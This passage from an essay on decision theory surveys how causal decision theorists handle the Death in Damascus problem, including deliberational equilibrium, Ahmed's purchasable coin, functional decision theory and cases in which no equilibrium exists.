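Joyce's Blackjack example doesn't fully support this reply. The card player's current beliefs give her a reason to look at her card, since she can expect to play better once she has seen it. At p = 0.8, the man in Damascus has no comparable reason to keep deliberating. Staying scores 7.4 now, but if he deliberates to the tie and then picks with equal chances, his current beliefs give him at most a 50 per cent chance of survival, which is worth 5. So if he should keep deliberating, the reason must be that the 7.4 depends on beliefs that ignore some of his evidence, not that he expects to do better. Plommer describes Joyce's grounds as fundamentally epistemic, which seems right on this point. This gives some support to Armendt's claim that Joyce has added a requirement about belief to a theory about choice.

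In practice, they give similar advice. Armendt recommends a shortcut, which is to "just pick". After a step or two of deliberation, many people will see that the recommendation keeps reversing and that they will have to break a tie, so they might as well do it straight away. This saves them from working out exactly where the equilibrium is, which can be very difficult in less symmetrical problems. If there are many options, they may also need a way to exclude those that would be worse at equilibrium.

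Armendt says that he, Arntzenius and Joyce can all endorse the shortcut, but it fits Joyce's view better than Armendt's. Suppose the man is still at p = 0.8 and picks Aleppo. By Armendt's principle, CDT endorses only Damascus for someone with those beliefs, unless recognising the pattern has already moved him to the point where the cities tie. Joyce can say that what matters is how the man would rate the cities at equilibrium.

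Armendt sees no great tension between the two accounts. He agrees with Joyce that foreseeable regret doesn't make an act irrational and that Egan's cases don't refute CDT. He also expects Joyce to agree that an agent may stop deliberating early if the drawbacks of continuing are too great. They still disagree about a man who could continue without any drawback but stops anyway. Armendt thinks this man acts rationally if he does what looks best to him at that moment, while Joyce thinks he has ignored evidence he should have used.

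### Beliefs about one's own choice

Isaac Levi raises a more basic objection, denying that deliberators have probabilities for their own acts. Joyce names Wolfgang Spohn as another notable decision theorist who rejects them. If they are right, the man has no value of p, so Joyce can't explain how the man reaches the tie or use the calculation 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 9 to answer the argument from regret. In the symmetric problem, the man could still reason that his evidence doesn't favour either city, put the probability of Death being in each at 0.5, and find that both score 5. But no such symmetry would lead the agent in Murder Lesion to a probability of 0.25 for the lesion.

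In *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion*, Spohn proposes a different way for CDT to take account of an agent's own decision-making. His "reflexive" models represent how an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions cause her acts. He uses them to argue that a causal theorist can justify taking only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem.

Even if people can have beliefs about their own choices, one might object to letting those beliefs affect what they ought to do. In *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions*, Hare and Hedden (2015) discuss what a person ought to do given her beliefs, whatever the facts are. In this sense, a hungry guest ought to eat delicious-looking hors d'oeuvres even if, unknown to her, they contain botulism. They examine theories that imply what they call Decision Dependence, the claim that what someone ought to do at a given time sometimes depends on what she then believes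 she will do. Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, accepts that CDT has this feature. She says that it "arises natively" from the theory's formula together with Jeffrey conditioning, a rule for revising beliefs that here keeps Death's reliability at 0.9 while p changes.

It can seem strange that a prediction about what someone will do should help justify doing it or not. If the man asks whether he should go to Aleppo, "you probably won't" doesn't sound like a reason to go. Joyce can reply that the prediction matters only as evidence about where Death is, just as a spy's report from Aleppo would. He can add that his final advice doesn't depend on what the man first expected to do. As long as the man starts with some doubt and his deliberation converges, he ends up at p = 0.5 and may go to either city. Armendt can't give this second reply, because on his view the right city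 depends on what the man expects when he stops deliberating.

Joyce's second reply is less effective when expecting to perform an act makes that act look better. Suppose that, instead of Death, a benefactor predicts the man's choice with 90 per cent reliability and leaves a prize worth 10 in the city where she expects him to be. If p is his probability of going to Aleppo, then Aleppo scores 1 + 8p and Damascus scores 9 − 8p. If he starts at p = 0.6, Aleppo looks better, so he becomes more confident that he will go there, which makes it look better still. If he starts at p = 0.4, the same process leads him to stay in Damascus. He uses all his free evidence in both cases, but what he ought to do depends on what he first expected to do.

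This does no harm when the prizes are equal. But suppose the benefactor would leave only 8 in Damascus. A man who starts at p = 0.4 would still find Damascus slightly better, become more confident that he will stay, and probably end up with the smaller prize. Joyce could answer that, given what this man believes by the end, there is probably no prize in Aleppo, and going there wouldn't change that.

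## The objection that Death can predict the pick

When the man's deliberation ends in a tie, each city scores 5, the value of an even chance of survival. But he also believes that Death has probably predicted whichever city he ends up in, so he gives himself only a one-in-ten chance of survival, which is worth 1. Both figures are correct. The 5 reflects his present uncertainty about where Death is, while the 1 is calculated by supposing that he goes to a particular city. The gap grows as Death becomes more reliable. If Death is right 999 times in 1,000, the cities still tie at 5, but the man can expect only 0.01 from whichever he chooses.

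Joyce discusses a similar objection to his treatment of Murder Lesion. Suppose 999 in 1,000 people with the lesion shoot, and only one in 1,000 people without it does. Someone who shoots is then almost certain to miss, so it may seem foolish to let her shoot. Joyce replies that the risks still balance. Shooters nearly always miss, but people who refrain nearly always pass up a shot that would have killed the despot. Likewise, in Death in Damascus, nearly everyone who flees dies in Aleppo, and nearly everyone who stays would have lived by fleeing.

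Joyce suspects that people resist this because such a strong correlation makes it seem that the lesion determines what the agent does. He doubts that an agent who can't see herself as free has a decision to make, and thinks we can only describe how she is likely to behave. This argument is more convincing about lesions than about Death, because a lesion that strengthens someone's nerve helps to cause the shooting, while an entry in Death's book doesn't affect where anyone goes.

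For the original problem, the point about balancing risks seems to be enough to answer the objection. The man's prospects are equally bad in both cities, and EDT doesn't favour either. The gap between 5 and 1 starts to matter when someone offers him a third option that Death can't predict.

### A coin for sale

Arif Ahmed added such an option in "Dicing with Death" (2014), which he presented as a counterexample to CDT. For a small fee, a merchant will let the man toss a fair coin to select his city. Death can predict whether the man will buy the toss, but not how the coin will land. Lu (2018), in *On Dicing with Death*, an undergraduate dissertation that defends CDT, reproduces Ahmed's table of payoffs. With a fee of 1, and with heads sending the man to Aleppo, it looks like this:

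| | Death in Aleppo, heads | Death in Aleppo, tails | Death in Damascus, heads | Death in Damascus, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Stay in Damascus | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Buy the coin | −1 | 9 | 9 | −1 |

Wherever Death is, the coin has an even chance of sending the man to the other city. Buying it therefore scores 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × (−1) = 4. Aleppo scores 10 times the probability that Death is in Damascus, and Damascus scores 10 times the probability that he is in Aleppo. These two scores always add to 10, so at least one is 5 or more. CDT therefore never recommends the coin, whatever the man believes about Death and however small the fee. Deliberating until the cities tie doesn't help, because each city then scores 5 and the coin still scores 4.

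EDT compares 4 with 1 and recommends buying, as it would at any fee below 4. Ahmed thinks the man obviously should buy, because about 500 of every 1,000 men who bought the coin would live, against about 100 of every 1,000 who picked a city themselves.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe the oddity from the agent's point of view in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). Their causal decision theorist, Carl, knows that he has a 50 per cent chance of survival if he uses the random coin and that Death can predict him if he doesn't. Yet when he works out what each act would cause, the coin appears worthless. They take this mismatch between his beliefs and his evaluations as evidence against CDT.

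Joyce's verdict on the two vials, a case with the same structure, commits him to saying that the man shouldn't buy the coin unless he has to decide about it before he picks a city. But the survival rates are the same whether the man decides in one step or two. Someone who finds the coin attractive because of those rates will wonder why the number of steps should matter.

Solomon (2025) offers a more recent defence, which sets the fee aside. At the tie, the man is 50 per cent confident that Death is in Aleppo. If Death is there, going to Aleppo means certain death, and if Death isn't there, it means certain survival. The coin replaces either outcome with an even chance of survival. It is therefore as likely to make the man's situation worse as better, and Solomon finds it plausible that the man should be indifferent to a free coin. By the same reasoning, he shouldn't pay for one.

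This explains clearly why a causal theorist would keep his money. It is unlikely to persuade anyone else, because the two possibilities are equally likely only if the man does not suppose that he goes to Aleppo. Given that he goes, Death is there with probability 0.9, and the coin would probably have helped.

### Paying to flee

*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein 2017) uses Ahmed's coin directly against Joyce. It begins with a version of the original problem in which the man values his life at $1,000, fleeing to Aleppo costs $1 and Death is a perfect predictor. If s is his probability of staying, staying scores 1,000 × (1 − s) and fleeing scores 1,000 × s − 1. At s = 0.9, fleeing scores 899 and staying scores 100. At s = 0.5005, both score 499.5.

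Soares and Levinstein object that an agent who follows this account will sometimes pay $1 to flee although she is certain to die in Aleppo. Soares's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made a stronger claim in *New paper* (2017), its announcement of their work. It said that someone who follows CDT will gladly pay any price for a "pointless flight from Death".

That is an exaggeration. If fleeing cost more than $1,000, staying would score higher wherever Death was, and CDT would forbid fleeing. Below that price, Joyce permits the man to flee but doesn't require it. Even if fleeing cost $900, Joyce would allow it when the man was 95 per cent confident that he would stay, because the two options would then score equally.

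The conference paper also assumes that a CDT agent breaks the tie by tossing a mental coin whose odds match her beliefs, so that she stays 50.05 per cent of the time. Death can predict how the coin will land, though she can't. Soares and Levinstein acknowledge that Joyce permits her to do anything once she is tied, including tossing a coin of any bias. They defend their assumption by noting that Joyce and Arntzenius both at least allow the matching coin, and by arguing that rational beliefs should be well calibrated. If an agent often reached ties like this one and then predictably stayed 90 per cent of the time, she would be ignoring evidence about herself if she believed she was 50.05 per cent likely to stay.

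The point about calibration has some force against Joyce. If the man knew that he always broke ties by staying at home, he would expect to stay, and so his options wouldn't be tied. Joyce therefore has to assume that the man can't foresee his own pick. But this doesn't require him to toss a coin with particular odds, since he could go whichever way his camel is facing, if he can't foresee that.

*Cheating Death in Damascus* appeared in revised form in the *Journal of Philosophy*, as Levinstein and Soares (2020). A manuscript of the revised version gives a different reason, namely that the agent will "most want" the matching coin. This departs further from Joyce, who thinks she has no reason to prefer it. It also seems wrong if Death can predict the coin, because Plommer's calculations showed that someone who has decided to toss a predictable coin will rate going straight to either city more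 highly than tossing it.

The assumption matters for one of their arguments about Murder Lesion. They calculate that if the link between shooting and the lesion is almost perfect, CDT agents will shoot a quarter of the time and average −7.5, while people who never shoot get 0. On Joyce's view, an agent at the tie could simply refrain from shooting, so his account doesn't imply the −7.5 average. The objection about fleeing doesn't depend on the mental coin, because Joyce allows the man to flee without one.

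The objection about buying a coin doesn't either. Levinstein and Soares present Ahmed's case, in which travel is free and a truly random coin costs $1. Buying the coin scores 499, and one of the cities always scores at least 500. They find it hard to believe that even committed defenders of CDT would decline the coin if they really faced Death. They conclude only that the case counts against Joyce's and Arntzenius's versions of CDT, and allow that some other version might recommend buying.

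They add a third destination, Mount Olympus, to raise a problem for every standard version of the theory. Survival is worth $1,000 and climbing Olympus costs $1,001, but anyone who dies there gets a conversation with the gods worth $1,501. Dying on Olympus is therefore worth $500, and surviving there is worth −$1. If Death is on Olympus, going to either city is worth $1,000 to the man and going to Olympus is worth $500. If Death is in one of the cities, going to that city is worth $0, going to the other is worth $1,000, and going to Olympus is worth −$1.

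Both cities therefore beat the climb whatever Death has predicted, so CDT rules out climbing. Yet if Death predicts perfectly, the man gets nothing in either city and $500 on the mountain. Causal theorists already face this argument in Newcomb's problem, where the act that is worse in every state also goes with the better result. Anyone who takes both boxes there has the same reason not to climb.

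### Functional decision theory

Levinstein and Soares propose replacing CDT with functional decision theory (FDT). An agent who follows FDT thinks of her choice as the output of a decision procedure, and asks what would happen given each possible output. Death's prediction depends on the same procedure, so when she supposes that the procedure sends her to Aleppo, she also supposes that Death is there. In the version with the $1 journey, she expects to die whichever city she chooses, so she stays to save the dollar. She also buys the random coin, and takes only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem.

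EDT gives the same advice in these cases, but Levinstein and Soares reject it because it can also recommend paying a blackmailer when payment is only a sign of good news. They concede that their own theory has a gap. A procedure with fixed inputs has only one possible output, so to consider a different output, the agent has to reason about what would be true if a mathematical fact were different. Nobody yet has a full theory of such reasoning, or of when two procedures are similar enough for one to count as depending on the other.

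### Can Death foresee how a tie is broken?

Wolfgang Schwarz defends CDT in a 2017 blog post, also called *Dicing with death*. If deliberation leaves the man undecided, something else must break the tie, and to the man it will look like chance. Schwarz points out that Ahmed's argument assumes Death can foresee this process but not the merchant's coin. He works through the alternatives, assuming that Death predicts perfectly whatever he can predict. With a fee of 1, the average results are as follows.

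| What Death can foresee | Following CDT | Following EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-break | 5 | 4 |
| The coin but not the tie-break | 5 | 0 |
| The tie-break but not the coin | 0 | 4 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

In the first two rows, the man who follows CDT stays undecided and gets an even chance of survival without paying. The man who follows EDT does worse because he either pays for a coin he doesn't need or decides on a city that Death has foreseen. If Death were right only nine times in ten, the zeros would become ones, but the comparison would have the same result.

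Lu argues that Death couldn't foresee the tie-break. Death couldn't extrapolate from the man's past behaviour, because the man has never been in this situation. Simulating the man's reasoning wouldn't help either, because the simulation would stop at the tie, as the reasoning does. This argument seems hasty, because someone who knew more about the man's brain or his camel might foresee his pick even though he can't.

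Joyce can't easily reply that Death can foresee only decisions that deliberation has settled. Picking would then be as good as tossing an unpredictable coin, and the man's pick wouldn't be evidence about where Death is. He would have no reason to regret it, but Joyce holds that he will. Joyce's account therefore has to deal with a Death who can foresee the tie-break.

Lu's other argument doesn't depend on how Death makes his predictions. It compares two goalkeepers who each save 99 per cent of penalties. One watches the kicker's muscles and face until the last moment. If the kicker has a gadget that randomises her shot but leaves a small scar, she should use it against him, because it stops him from reading her. The other goalkeeper chooses a side when she steps onto the pitch and then closes his eyes. Lu thinks the gadget would only scar her against him, and that people who want to buy Ahmed's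 coin are confusing Death with the goalkeeper who is still watching.

The comparison helps explain why a causal theorist would refuse the coin, since Death, like the goalkeeper, has already made his prediction. But if the goalkeeper with closed eyes stops 99 per cent of ordinary shots, kickers who use the gadget will score about half the time, and kickers who don't will almost never score. Anyone persuaded by the survival rates in Damascus will want the gadget too. Lu accepts that causal theorists will fare badly in Ahmed's case if it is a genuine decision problem and they can't randomise for free, but he blames the situation rather than the theory.

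### What being undecided is worth

Schwarz denies that CDT recommends staying undecided in the version where Death can foresee the tie-break but not the coin. In Skyrms's model, the man compares each option with the value of his present indecision. That value is usually the average of the options' scores, but Schwarz thinks it can be lower, for instance if indecision is painful. In this version, the man is certain to die if he remains undecided, so his indecision is worth 0. Going to Aleppo and staying in Damascus each score 5 and the coin scores 4, so all three look better than remaining undecided, and the tie is not an equilibrium.

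Nothing else is an equilibrium either. If the man is sure that he will go to one city, the other looks better. If he is sure that he will buy the coin, he thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, so going straight to Aleppo scores 5 and buying the coin scores only 4. CDT may therefore permit none of his options. Schwarz notes that the same thing happens in the original problem, which has no coin, if Death can foresee the tie-break.

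This conflicts with Joyce's definition of the status quo as the average of the options' scores, which is 5 at the tie. On his definition, the options can't all be better than the status quo, because they can't all exceed their own average. Schwarz's valuation allows them all to be better, so the man could then meet Joyce's requirement to seek the good only by raising the probability of every option at once, which is impossible.

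Averaging goes wrong here because where the man ends up is related to where Death is, which is the reason Plommer gave about predictable coins. A forum post, *Making equilibrium CDT into FDT in one+ easy step*, makes this point with the $1 journey. At equilibrium the agent values her position at 499.5. But a perfect Death will certainly kill her, and she has about an even chance of paying the dollar, so her position is worth about −0.5. The 499.5 figure would be right if Death knew only her probability of fleeing and chose his destination independently with the same odds.

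Schwarz seems to be right about how well the man can expect to do. Joyce describes the status quo as the agent's total wellbeing, and a value of 5 is too high for someone who thinks he has at most one chance in ten of surviving. But Joyce's main argument for the tie is that if either city came out ahead, that would itself be new evidence about Death. This argument doesn't depend on the status quo or the value of indecision. Joyce could keep using the average to compare acts without treating it as a measure of how well the man can expect to do.

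He could also deny that the man is choosing whether to be undecided. Schwarz returned to the subject in 2021 in *Decision problems without equilibria*, and Dmitri Gallow made a similar point in a comment on it. Suppose indecision counts as a third option and always leads to death. The only equilibrium then gives indecision a probability of zero and each city one half. But a man with those probabilities is undecided, so the theory would both require and forbid indecision. Schwarz agrees that indecision isn't a further option, but he replies that any theory that can recommend it as the outcome of deliberation still has to take its drawbacks into account.

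Schwarz is unsure what CDT should recommend when there is no equilibrium. Perhaps every choice is irrational, or perhaps decision theory gives no answer. In the 2017 post he also suggests ranking the states by how well the man can expect to do in each, which puts deciding to buy the coin first. A defender of CDT would then recommend what Ahmed recommends, though only as a fallback.

### When being undecided is punished

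The 2021 post includes a case aimed at people who, like Joyce, treat the end of deliberation as a state of belief. In this case, Death predicts the man's acts with only 60 per cent reliability, but Death's sister will kill him at once if he ends up unsure what he will do. He has a 40 per cent chance of survival if he commits to either city, but none if his deliberation ends in the tie. Schwarz suggests that he should commit, although he would regret either choice.

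Joyce has an answer for a man who hasn't yet reached the tie. Full Information covers only freely available evidence, and evidence is not freely available if gathering it gets the man killed. He may therefore stop early and go wherever looks best then, as Armendt would advise. The case is harder for a perfectly rational man, who on Joyce's view is at the tie from the start. The sister would kill him and spare someone who had rashly made up his mind. Joyce could say that she is punishing people for being rational, much as Gibbard and Harper said that the predictor in Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality.
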